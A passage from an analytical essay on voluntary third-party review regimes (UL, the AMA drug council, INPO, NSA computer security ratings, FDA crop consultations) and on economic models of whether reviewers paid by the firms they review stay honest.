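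A manufacturer may still sell an unlisted machine, but an employer who uses it at work generally breaks OSHA's rules, with exceptions such as custom-made equipment that its maker has tested. Manufacturers can now choose among laboratories on price and speed. They could also look for the most lenient one, so rigorous review depends heavily on how well OSHA supervises the laboratories.

### The AMA's drug council

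In 1905, American drug makers did not have to disclose what was in their products. Many sold doctors "proprietary" medicines, brand-name mixtures whose ingredients were secret or falsely described. These companies also advertised in medical journals, including the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). In *Letter from Chicago*, Simmons (1905), JAMA's editor, announced a new council to advise the journal on which advertisements to accept. The council would also judge drugs that nobody had offered to advertise, and list those it approved in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. Its 15 members included Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who later enforced the first federal drug law.

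A company that failed the review could not advertise in JAMA, and the AMA tried to extend the penalty by asking the country's other medical journals to refuse advertisements for unofficial remedies that the Council had not passed. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908), a protest from the independent medical press, called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable" and predicted that few would follow it. Even sympathetic journals may have found it hard to give up the income. The Michigan State Medical Society's journal adopted a rule against advertising remedies that the Council had disapproved, but *Inconsistency, Thou Art* (1907) accused the journal of continuing to take money from the makers of proprietary drugs.

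Doctors also learned to distrust products that were missing from the book. A California medical journal told them to be suspicious of any such product, since it might be legitimate but probably wasn't. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) objected that this amounted to a boycott, and that the Council's founders had promised not to hold a product's absence against it. The journal was teaching buyers to treat a missing listing as a bad sign, and Grossman and Milgrom's theory of voluntary disclosure depends on buyers making that kind of inference.

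Puckner, the Council's secretary, wrote in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (1919) that the Council examined all of the more important or widely promoted proprietary drugs, whether or not their makers had asked. If a drug failed and its maker could not or would not fix the problem, the Council published a report explaining why the drug had failed.

The Council had ten rules. A company had to disclose the amounts of its drug's ingredients and supply a method for checking them. It could not advertise most drugs to the public, make exaggerated claims, or give a drug a name that suggested the disease it was meant to treat. The Council also refused useless drugs and those that combined ingredients without good reason.

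The disclosure rules addressed a real danger. The maker of Venarsen disclosed only that the drug was an "organic arsenic compound" and how much arsenic it contained. Some doctors injected it into patients' veins, believing it resembled salvarsan, an effective treatment for syphilis. According to Puckner, the arsenic in Venarsen was in a form known to be inactive.

Before rejecting a drug, the Council told its maker what was wrong, and the maker could correct the label, withdraw a claim or reveal an ingredient. Approval usually lasted three years, after which the Council reexamined the drug and the evidence for it. Puckner reported that companies had largely stopped publishing chemically impossible formulas, but some had switched to formulas that were accurate but too vague to identify the drug.

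JAMA's later editor, Fishbein, wrote in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that no manufacturer paid "one cent" for a review. The AMA paid for the work out of its publishing income. The Council therefore had no clients to lose, but much of the publishing income came from advertisers, so the AMA risked losing an advertising sale whenever the Council refused a drug.

Puckner was frank about the Council's weaknesses. Much of the knowledge about proprietary drugs came from research that their makers had done or paid for. The Council published each adverse report only once, while the company repeated its advertisements until doctors forgot the report. A company could also earn doctors' trust with well-made ordinary drugs and then use that trust to sell a doubtful one. Puckner also acknowledged that some valuable drugs were missing from the book because their makers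 would not follow the rules.

The worst failure of voluntary review came in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was poisonous. The Council had not accepted the product. After patients began to die, the AMA's laboratory identified the poison as diethylene glycol, the solvent Massengill had used. The AMA could warn doctors, but it could not keep an unreviewed drug off the market. The drug killed 107 people, according to *Allied Against Reform*, by the historian Dominique Tobbell. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

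The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked, so the Council still had a job that the government didn't do. In 1955, however, the AMA ended the program under which approved products carried its Seal of Acceptance. Defenders of the decision said companies were introducing new drugs faster than a committee of experts could assess them. Critics blamed JAMA's loss of advertising income, since companies that disliked the Council's rules could advertise in magazines mailed free to doctors. It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*, says the AMA's policing ended gradually, from 1953 through 1960.

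The AMA already depended on advertising. *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, a critical history from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reports that drug advertising had covered a growing share of the association's expenses since Fishbein became editor in 1924. But advertising income rose steeply once the checks were gone. It was about $2.7 million in 1951, or 30 percent of the AMA's total income, and $10.1 million in 1963. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the drug industry was expanding quickly and had many new products to promote.

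Drug advertisements in those years were often poor. Ruge cites a survey of advertisements for 34 important drugs in six leading medical journals, including JAMA, over the nine months ending in March 1959. Of these advertisements, 89 percent omitted side effects or dismissed them in a short phrase. In early 1960 JAMA reported 35 cases of baby girls born with male characteristics after their mothers took the hormone Norlutin during pregnancy. For the next three months, Norlutin advertisements in JAMA did not mention this, and the journal did not ask the company to add a warning. Without a similar survey from before 1955, we can't tell whether advertisements had become worse, but the AMA was clearly no longer stopping bad ones.

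The government had little power to take over. The Federal Trade Commission could not act against an advertisement aimed only at doctors if it listed the ingredients and contained no important falsehood. Under the law, doctors were presumed able to judge the claims for themselves.

Congress closed both gaps in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe. Companies now had to give the FDA substantial evidence that a drug worked, and the FDA gained control over prescription drug advertising. The AMA had opposed letting the FDA judge whether drugs worked. Its board chair, Hugh Hussey, argued that only a patient's own doctor could decide that, even though the AMA's Council had spent half a century rejecting drugs for lack of medical value.

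By then the AMA had moved closer to the industry. Austin Smith, a former editor of JAMA, was president of the drug makers' trade association. Tobbell argues that a shared fear of a larger government role in medicine brought the two groups together. The Council had shown that experts could judge a drug's ingredients, claims and value before doctors prescribed it. Congress made that work compulsory mainly in response to disasters, and the AMA, the Council's parent organization, resisted the final step.

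### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of it. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, a presidential commission concluded that following the regulations was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities founded INPO that year. It was meant to supplement the work of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

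Utilities had reason to worry about one another's plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year and kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed until 1985. A second accident anywhere in the country might have closed many more reactors. According to an account of INPO published by the NRC, the industry recognized that any one utility's actions affected all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. In 1979 most utilities also had a monopoly in their own territory, so they could share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor.

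Insurance gave each utility a more direct reason to take part. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities own the mutual company that insures American nuclear plants against damage, and that company expects its members to belong to INPO. The NRC requires plants to carry this insurance if they can get it on reasonable terms. No law names INPO, but a utility that left would soon have trouble with its insurer and then with the NRC.

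Devanney also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accident liability, made reactor owners insure one another. Every owner has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. But in 1979 the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than a long shutdown would cost. Owners were probably motivated more by fear of what the public and the NRC would do after another accident.

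INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its team combines INPO staff with experienced employees on loan from other utilities. They spend about two weeks at the site watching people operate and repair the plant, and compare what they see with INPO's written performance objectives. Utilities help draft those objectives, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Because INPO examines how people work, its inspectors can criticize a plant that complies with every regulation.

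The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives one another's grades. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among colleagues whose companies that plant had put at risk. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. In a talk at Stanford's CISAC, James Ellis, a former president of INPO, listed chief executives' involvement, the grades and the insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

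The CSIS presentation records that some member utilities challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and that senior executives responded by giving it more power. If a plant's managers do not act on a finding, INPO can take it to the company's board. Pressure from INPO can lead to a change of executives or even the shutdown of a plant.

INPO's peer pressure sometimes had little effect until the regulator showed that it would act. By Rees's account, INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left.

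The NRC has also rewarded cooperation. In 1985 it held off writing its own training rules while utilities sought INPO accreditation for their training programs. The two still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the U.S. submission under an international nuclear safety treaty.

INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential. Its defenders believe that this lets plant staff speak more openly and inspectors write more bluntly. A public interest group sued to see safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. People who live near a plant therefore cannot see its grade or judge whether the inspectors were too generous. They have to rely on the NRC, which publishes its own findings.

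American nuclear plants improved after 1979. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, each of which meant something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one a year. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. A plant that keeps breaking down cannot reach that level, though high output alone does not show that a plant is safe.

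It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no similar plants outside the program for comparison. The studies of 33/50 and Responsible Care did have such comparisons. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, operators gained experience, and several troubled plants closed. Changes in ownership mattered too. In a 2012 study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors' output rose by about 10 percent when states deregulated electricity and companies that specialized in running reactors bought them.

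People close to the industry also credit others besides INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, mostly credited the utilities' own staff and named the industry's insurer and research institute among the other contributors. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* credits leadership, safety culture and first-line supervisors along with self-regulation. INPO very likely helped, since it spread lessons that had failed to reach Three Mile Island and got failing managers replaced, but the improvement in the averages cannot show how much it helped.

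The inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies should set up something like INPO. Its co-chairman, former EPA head William Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

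### Who made refusal costly

In all three cases, someone other than the reviewer made it hard for a firm to refuse review. Insurers and building inspectors kept unlisted products out of buildings, journals turned away advertisers that lacked approval, and the nuclear industry's insurer and regulator backed INPO. Outsiders can make joining more valuable without the reviewer relaxing its standards, which helps explain how UL and INPO combined wide participation with demanding checks.

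It also matters whether those outsiders gain or lose when the reviewer is strict. Fire insurers saved money if UL refused a dangerous product, and utilities were safer if INPO was hard on a badly run plant. The AMA lost advertising income whenever it enforced its Council's decisions. Of the three, only the AMA gave up its penalty, and it did so as drug advertising was becoming more lucrative.

These three reviewers are well known partly because they made their approval matter, so we can't judge from them how often such an arrangement works. Responsible Care also had a possible enforcer, its trade association, which had the power to expel members but didn't use it in the program's first decade.

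## What happens when a government agency does the reviewing?

UL, the AMA and INPO needed outsiders to put firms that refused review at a disadvantage. A government agency has other ways to persuade firms, since it may be a large customer for the products it reviews or have legal power over their makers.

In 1983 the National Security Agency (NSA) began evaluating the security of commercial computer systems. In the 1990s the FDA began consulting with companies on genetically engineered crops. Companies could legally sell their products without taking part in either program. Few computer makers sought the NSA's higher ratings, but nearly every developer of a genetically engineered food crop has consulted the FDA.

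### The Orange Book's seven classes

In the 1960s, organizations began using computers that many people could share at once. Military agencies then had to keep secret files from users of the same machine who lacked clearance. A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this adequately. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the government spent most of the next decade funding research on secure operating systems. In the late 1970s, the department decided instead to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. Manufacturers disliked this less because they would not have to build systems to government specifications.

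In 1981 the NSA opened an evaluation center, later named the National Computer Security Center, and in August 1983 it published the criteria. The document, called the Orange Book after the color of its cover, sorted systems into seven classes.

| Class | What the system had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing (it had failed to meet any higher class) |
| C1 | Let users keep others from reading or destroying their files |
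| C2 | Also identify each user at login and record actions that affect security |
| B1 | Also label data by sensitivity and enforce rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Also follow a formal security policy and deal with hidden channels that could leak data |
| B3 | Also confine security to a core small enough to analyze and test |
| A1 | Offer the same features as B3, with a mathematical analysis of the design |

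The largest change for users came between C2 and B1. On a C2 system, the owner of a secret report could let any colleague read it. A B1 system blocked colleagues who lacked the right clearance, even if the owner wanted to share the report with them. The classes above B1 mostly required stronger evidence that these protections worked.

The NSA expected companies to have their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military needed.

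### A free evaluation with a long wait

A company applied by describing its product, its likely customers and the security rating it hoped to earn. According to *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), the National Computer Security Center's guide for vendors, the NSA then decided whether the product was useful enough to the government to justify the evaluators' time. Evaluators first studied the design, mainly from the company's documents, and gave it a provisional rating. They later tested the finished product and in some cases tried to break into it. Finally, the NSA published a report and added the product to a public list.

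The evaluators came from the NSA and a few research organizations that worked for the government. They charged no fee, but the company had to train them, answer their questions and pay for any improvements its product needed. In the mid-1990s a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after a preliminary review, and higher classes took longer, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*. By then the law also barred the NSA from directly evaluating products that were not meant to protect classified information, so the program had to turn away some willing companies.

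By 1990 the NSA was completing only about five evaluations a year. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 study, reports that many evaluators had little experience developing or analyzing complex systems. "We don't speed things up," a staff member at the NSA's center told the study's committee. A company might take three to six years to develop and release a product, and the rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced that product.

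The database company Sybase spent five years developing a product to meet the B1 requirements and released it in February 1990. The NSA had not finished its criteria for databases, so it could not yet evaluate the product. The Air Force adopted it anyway, and the committee expected the Air Force to use it for a full year before any evaluation results appeared.

The NSA later tried to shorten the wait for new versions of products it had already rated by letting a company's own trained analyst examine each change. An NSA board would then decide whether the rating still applied. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) proposed a larger change, in which an independent team would review a product's design before release and customers' reports would then reveal faults in how the company had built it. Products would reach the market sooner, but the first customers would have less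 protection.

### Disputes over what the criteria meant

IBM was among the first companies to get an unwelcome result. Its RACF product added security controls to IBM mainframes, and a 1982 draft of the criteria had listed it as an example of a likely C2 product. In 1984 the NSA rated it C1. The surviving documents do not give the reason, but according to Lipner, discussions at the time centered on RACF's failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, had this protection and earned a C2 rating at about the same time.

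Lipner thinks IBM should have expected this problem from reading the Orange Book. The result also suggests that the NSA was not rubber-stamping, since it gave a major supplier a lower rating than either expected.

Other disagreements arose because the criteria were vague. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Companies and evaluators argued over whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages, and over how far login rules should apply to operators who worked in the machine room and had physical access to the computer. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared an understanding of such terms, but other people did the evaluating. The NSA had also removed the examples of real systems from the final version, so evaluators had no agreed cases to compare a product with.

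In 1985 the NSA opened an online forum where evaluators and companies could discuss the criteria, and they posted more than 2,500 entries over 15 years. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything that evaluators felt might be relevant to security. A former employee of one company told Lipner that evaluators "made up" an interpretation when a product did not work the way they thought it should. The evaluators had required special protection for a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted user or program could attack it.

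The NSA eventually issued official interpretations of disputed requirements. According to the National Computer Security Center, experienced evaluators drafted them and revised them after companies commented. Lipner writes that companies found the process opaque and one-sided. He reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later worked at Microsoft. Companies' complaints get more weight in his history than in the NSA's documents.

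Evaluators also asked for more and more documents. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on more because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to rate them. Companies often had incomplete or outdated records of their designs, so they hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to their own engineers.

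### "C2 by '92"

By 1990 the NSA had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had reached B1, according to Lipner. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, both from Honeywell, had reached B2 or above. (The National Academies chapter gives 13 at C2 as of late October.)

Companies had little reason to seek ratings, because government agencies that nominally required rated products often bought unrated ones. The National Academies committee examined 30 federal requests for bids from 1989. Five contained no security requirements, and only 13 called for the standards of the NSA or its civilian counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers from one request because none that met it were available.

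A government committee had issued a stronger rule in 1987. It gave federal agencies and their contractors until 1992 to put C2-level protections on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. The NSA promoted the goal with the slogan "C2 by '92".

Participation rose, though much of the increase came after the deadline. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Some of these were repeat evaluations of new versions. Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems rated C2, and it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial system that had not been evaluated.

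The rule gave companies no reason to go beyond C2. Of the 76 evaluations, 33 were at C1 or C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. In 1990 Digital Equipment canceled the last high-security evaluation sought by a major manufacturer because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consulting firm.

Businesses did not want the mandatory controls that the higher classes required. According to the National Academies chapter, corporate security officers spent most of their time on employees who misused information they were allowed to see, such as one who copied personnel records and revealed them to friends. Security labels do little to stop such misuse. The controls also caused trouble for the military. In one Navy experiment, an email system that enforced them was almost unusable.

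Export rules discouraged companies further by making it harder to sell the very secure systems that the government was encouraging them to build. The government reviewed every proposed export of a system that could be rated B3 or A1. It had approved all the applications in the previous three years, about 15 a year, but large computer makers, which often earned half of their revenue abroad, feared delay.

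It is uncertain how much the ratings improved security. C2 features such as individual logins and activity records are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

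The NSA evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own programs. A company that sold in both the United States and Europe often needed two evaluations. Governments in North America and Europe therefore combined their standards into the Common Criteria, and in October 1998 five countries agreed to accept one another's results.

The United States also moved most evaluations to commercial laboratories. In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the new system. NIST accredited the laboratories, and government reviewers checked their findings before issuing a certificate. Companies now chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, which created a conflict of interest.

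Under the Common Criteria, the company writes a "security target" stating what its product is supposed to do. Customers can also publish a "protection profile" listing the features they need. The laboratory checks the product against these claims at one of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thorough the examination was. A product with weak protections can still earn a high level, because the laboratory checks only what the company claims.

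A purchasing rule again increased participation. In Robinson's *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, the NSA official Michael Jacobs argued that the government needed such a rule as a "pulling mechanism". From July 2002, agencies generally had to buy evaluated security products for systems that handled classified information or intelligence work. The GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that NIAP's list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, when another 142 were under evaluation.

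The evaluations were still slow. A manager at the network equipment maker Cisco said that 10 to 18 months was common and that six months should be the maximum, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006). Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told the GAO that the list lacked the latest versions.

Critics also doubted that the evaluations found much. "You are testing the paperwork," said Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). According to the article, the four lowest levels required laboratories to assess the development process and its documents but not the software, and 181 of the 186 products on a then-recent list were at those levels. Wesley Higaki, who managed product certification at the security company Symantec, said his company was "just going through the motions". The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro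 said that some companies went to a second laboratory when the first would not give them the result they wanted.

The program's defenders had some evidence that evaluations found problems. NIAP officials told the GAO that nearly every product had flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven companies the GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products. But a company could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation and still get its certificate.

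NIAP had no overall figures on flaws or fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting these figures. Without them, neither the critics nor the defenders could show how much the program improved security.

NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, acknowledged that delay was a "huge problem" but said the program now let companies have only the changes in a new version evaluated. Dale rejected Higaki's request to start evaluations earlier in development because NIAP wanted to examine finished products. Jacobs had already cautioned that a certificate was better than nothing but was not an NSA guarantee.

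According to Lipner, the governments behind the Common Criteria eventually agreed with critics that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents had brought no benefit. In 2014 the American program announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of specific features.

### The FDA's crop consultations

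Under a policy the FDA announced in 1992, companies that develop genetically engineered crops are responsible for making sure that food from those crops is safe. They need the FDA's approval only if the crop contains a new substance that counts as a food additive, generally one that experts do not already recognize as safe. The FDA encouraged developers to consult it before selling food from any genetically engineered crop.

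An early consultation, on the Flavr Savr tomato, ended in 1994. Its developer, Calgene, had added a gene for an enzyme that gives resistance to two antibiotics used in medicine. The FDA had not evaluated this enzyme in food before. Calgene and the agency worked out how to test it, and the FDA approved the enzyme as a food additive.

A developer can ask the FDA early on which data it will need. Once its own safety assessment is complete, it sends the agency a summary. In its guidance to developers, the FDA (1997) asks for:

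- the source and function of the added genes
- the amount of any new protein in the food
- any evidence that the protein is toxic or could cause allergies
- a comparison of the food's nutrients and natural toxins with those of the parent plant or other common varieties

A team that includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reads the summary. Within about four weeks, the team is supposed to identify any safety or legal issue the developer has not addressed. It can ask for more information or meet the developer's scientists. The FDA estimates a submission takes a developer about 150 hours.

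When the team is satisfied, the FDA sends the developer a letter saying it has no questions about the developer's assessment. The FDA also uses the letter to remind the developer that the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety, according to the agency's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. In the letter, the FDA neither approves the food nor states that it has found the food safe.

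Participation has been very high. In its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), the FDA wrote that it believed every developer with a genetically engineered food on the American market had consulted it first. That belief did not come from an audit, but the agency still describes participation as routine. It had completed more than 45 consultations by January 2001 and 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019).

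In 2006 the FDA added a smaller voluntary review for plants that are still in field trials, in case traces of a new protein reach the food supply by accident. This review covers only the new protein, and the FDA still expects a full consultation if the developer decides to sell the crop.

### Is reading a summary enough?

The main criticism of the consultations is that the FDA relies on information from the company that wants to sell the crop. Some critics want government or university laboratories to verify that information. The FDA looks for unresolved problems that would lead it to take legal action if the food went on sale, but it acknowledges in its guidance that it "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of the company's data.

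The agency argues that the summary is only a starting point, because its scientists can ask for supporting data and discuss them with the developer. In 1994, members of its outside advisory committees agreed that this was an appropriate level of oversight for the crops then under development. In a 2019 statement, reposted by ABLE India as *US FDA's senior officials express importance of plant biotechnology consultation program*, senior FDA officials called the evaluation rigorous and said no food safety concerns had emerged after any of the 184 consultations.

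That record is reassuring about the crops but, like a high pass rate, it is weaker evidence of the review's rigor. The agency's questions may have led developers to change or abandon some crops, but outsiders can't easily count those cases because the public inventory described in the FDA's *Final Biotechnology Consultations* lists only completed consultations. The review's rigor would be easier to judge if someone rechecked completed reviews using developers' full data instead of their summaries.

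### The 2001 proposal and genome-edited plants

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it and submit their data at least 120 days before selling a genetically engineered food. Three public meetings in 1999 and more than 35,000 written comments had produced no new scientific evidence against the foods on the market, but some people doubted that companies would keep notifying the agency voluntarily. The agency also expected new techniques to bring more unfamiliar substances into food, some of which might need approval as additives.

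BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001) pointed out that the proposal would have required notice but not approval. It would also have made the process more open by providing for disclosure that a notice existed, whereas the FDA disclosed a consultation only after it ended. The proposed rule also set out the replies the agency could give, including one for a notice that did not adequately support the developer's conclusions.

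Both industry and consumer groups welcomed the plan. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2001) called it a milestone in maintaining consumer confidence. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for food retailers, also supported it in *Proposed Pre-Market Notification Regulation for Bioengineered Foods* (2001). Consumers Union (2001) wanted companies to supply enough data for the FDA to determine whether each food was safe, and noted that future crops might come from countries that did not assess safety themselves. Companies that already consulted the FDA had little to lose from a rule that would also bind less careful competitors.

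The requirement never took effect, and consultation is still voluntary. The biotechnology association, now called BIO, seems content with that. BIO (2017) told the FDA that the process had worked well and did not demand too much information, though it asked for faster reviews.

The voluntary system now also covers genome-edited plants, which have targeted changes to their DNA. The first to complete a consultation, in February 2019, was a Calyxt soybean with more oleic acid, a fatty acid. In 2024 the FDA issued guidance that offers developers two voluntary routes. The agency recommends a meeting for foods less likely to raise safety questions and expects this to take less time than a consultation, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Issues Guidance on Voluntary Premarket Engagement for Food*. It still recommends a full consultation for foods with the riskier characteristics described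 in the guidance.

The FDA notes that it does not evaluate a product in a meeting as it does in a consultation. This lighter route gives its scientists more time for unusual crops, but it relies on developers to judge correctly, at least at first, whether their product needs a meeting or a consultation. The FDA can ask further questions if a meeting reveals a problem. The American Seed Trade Association published a guide to these meetings in February 2026 (ASTA (2026)).

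### Why crop developers took part and computer makers held back

The FDA's legal powers probably explain much of the difference. The NSA could not stop a company from selling an unrated computer, and it depended on purchasing rules that other agencies often failed to follow. The FDA can go to court to seize an unsafe food, halt its sale or punish those responsible. A company that has spent years developing a crop would much rather learn of an objection before farmers plant it.

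Crop developers were also already dealing with other regulators. The Agriculture Department considers whether a new crop could harm other plants or the environment, and the EPA regulates crops that produce their own pesticides. According to the FDA (2011), a submission to the Agriculture Department contains some of the information the FDA asks for, so consulting the FDA required less extra work.

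Buyers' demands are harder to measure. Retailers supported mandatory notice, which suggests that food companies wanted the FDA involved because public distrust of a crop could hurt their sales. A developer whose crop lacked the FDA's letter might have struggled to find buyers. Most computer customers, by contrast, cared more about speed and features than about a security rating. They began to insist on ratings only when a purchasing rule required it, and only at the level the rule specified.

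Delay also did less harm to crop developers than to computer makers. Once the FDA has reviewed an engineered trait, a developer can usually breed it into other varieties without another consultation. Computer makers, however, released new versions every few years, and each one could make an existing rating out of date.

The FDA's questions are also clearer than the NSA's were. FDA scientists ask whether a food contains a new toxin or allergen and how its nutrients compare with those of an ordinary variety. Because they are comparing it with a familiar food, a developer can largely predict their questions. A computer maker could not be sure what the NSA would count as a "named object" until the evaluators had decided.

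The FDA also asked for much less. A developer could satisfy it with a summary of tests that a careful company would have run anyway, while a computer maker that wanted a B2 rating might have to redesign its product. Most of the NSA's participants chose C2 or B1, which they could reach by adding features to products they already sold.

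## Can a reviewer that depends on the firms it reviews be honest?

Fees are the most obvious way a reviewer can depend on the firms it reviews. A laboratory that computer makers paid under the Common Criteria could lose a client by being strict. A reviewer may also need a firm's data and expertise, as the NSA's evaluators did when computer makers had to train them. Its staff may also hope to work for the firm one day.

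These kinds of dependence need different remedies. A government that pays for reviews out of taxes removes the dependence on fees, but its reviewers still need the firm's data and may still want jobs there.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a laboratory finds a dangerous fault in a client's product. If it fails the product, the client leaves and the laboratory loses future fees worth 30. If it passes the product and someone later exposes the false result, it loses 200 in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Honesty is the more profitable choice when:

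chance of exposure × penalty > fees lost by failing the client

| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty for a false pass | Fees lost by failing the client | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 | Pass the product |
| 15% | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | Fail the product |

A larger penalty would help only up to the value of the laboratory's assets. At a 5 percent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 600, but a laboratory with assets of 200 can lose only 200. The other options are to raise the chance of exposure, for example by back-checking a fifth of all results, or to stop the laboratory's fees from depending on what it finds.

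A firm that chooses its own reviewer needs to find only one who is willing to pass a dangerous product, even though many reviewers would refuse whatever the fee.

### Choosing a friendly reviewer

Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model how the owner of a technology chooses a certifier to persuade users to adopt it. The more a certifier sympathizes with the owner, the more readily it approves the technology, and the less its approval persuades users. The owner therefore looks for the most sympathetic certifier whose approval will still convince them.

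Lerner and Tirole conclude that owners of attractive technologies can therefore use friendly certifiers and make few concessions to users. Owners of weaker technologies have to accept a stricter certifier or offer users more, such as free licenses. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) found evidence of this pattern. Better standards tended to come from organizations friendlier to the technology's owners.

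Shopping for a certifier does limited harm in this model because users know how friendly each certifier is to firms, but real buyers often don't know this. To judge a TRUSTe seal correctly, for example, a website visitor would have had to know that TRUSTe checked sites less thoroughly than the Better Business Bureau did.

Firms can shop for a lenient reviewer more easily when failed reviews stay secret. Certifiers may keep failures secret partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013, *Fear of Rejection?*). This secrecy weakens the protection that even honest reviewers offer. Suppose three laboratories each catch a certain fault 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. A firm whose product has the fault has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one pass if it can try all three and hide its failures.

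Some firms prefer a strict reviewer. A little-known company may choose the hardest test available because passing would let it charge much more. A firm with something to hide would rather have a lenient reviewer, and some firms can choose the individuals who review them. American food companies, for example, can pick the experts who judge whether a new ingredient is safe.

### When reputation is enough

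A reviewer that sells false results risks losing the trust that makes its approval valuable. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out when this risk is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In Strausz's model, sellers arrive one at a time, each with a single product. Suppose each product is worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows the value until a buyer has used the product. A certifier will measure the value and announce it for a fee. It can also offer to announce a value of $100 in exchange for a bribe. Buyers discover any lie when they use the product, and they never trust that certifier again.

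Suppose the fee is $25 and testing costs the certifier nothing. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 will pay for certification. The rest sell uncertified for $25, the average value of products in that group. The certifier therefore earns $12.50 per seller on average, because half of the sellers pay the fee. A seller with a poor product would get $100 instead of $25 with a false certificate, so it would pay a bribe of up to $75. The certifier refuses if:

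present value of future honest business ≥ $75

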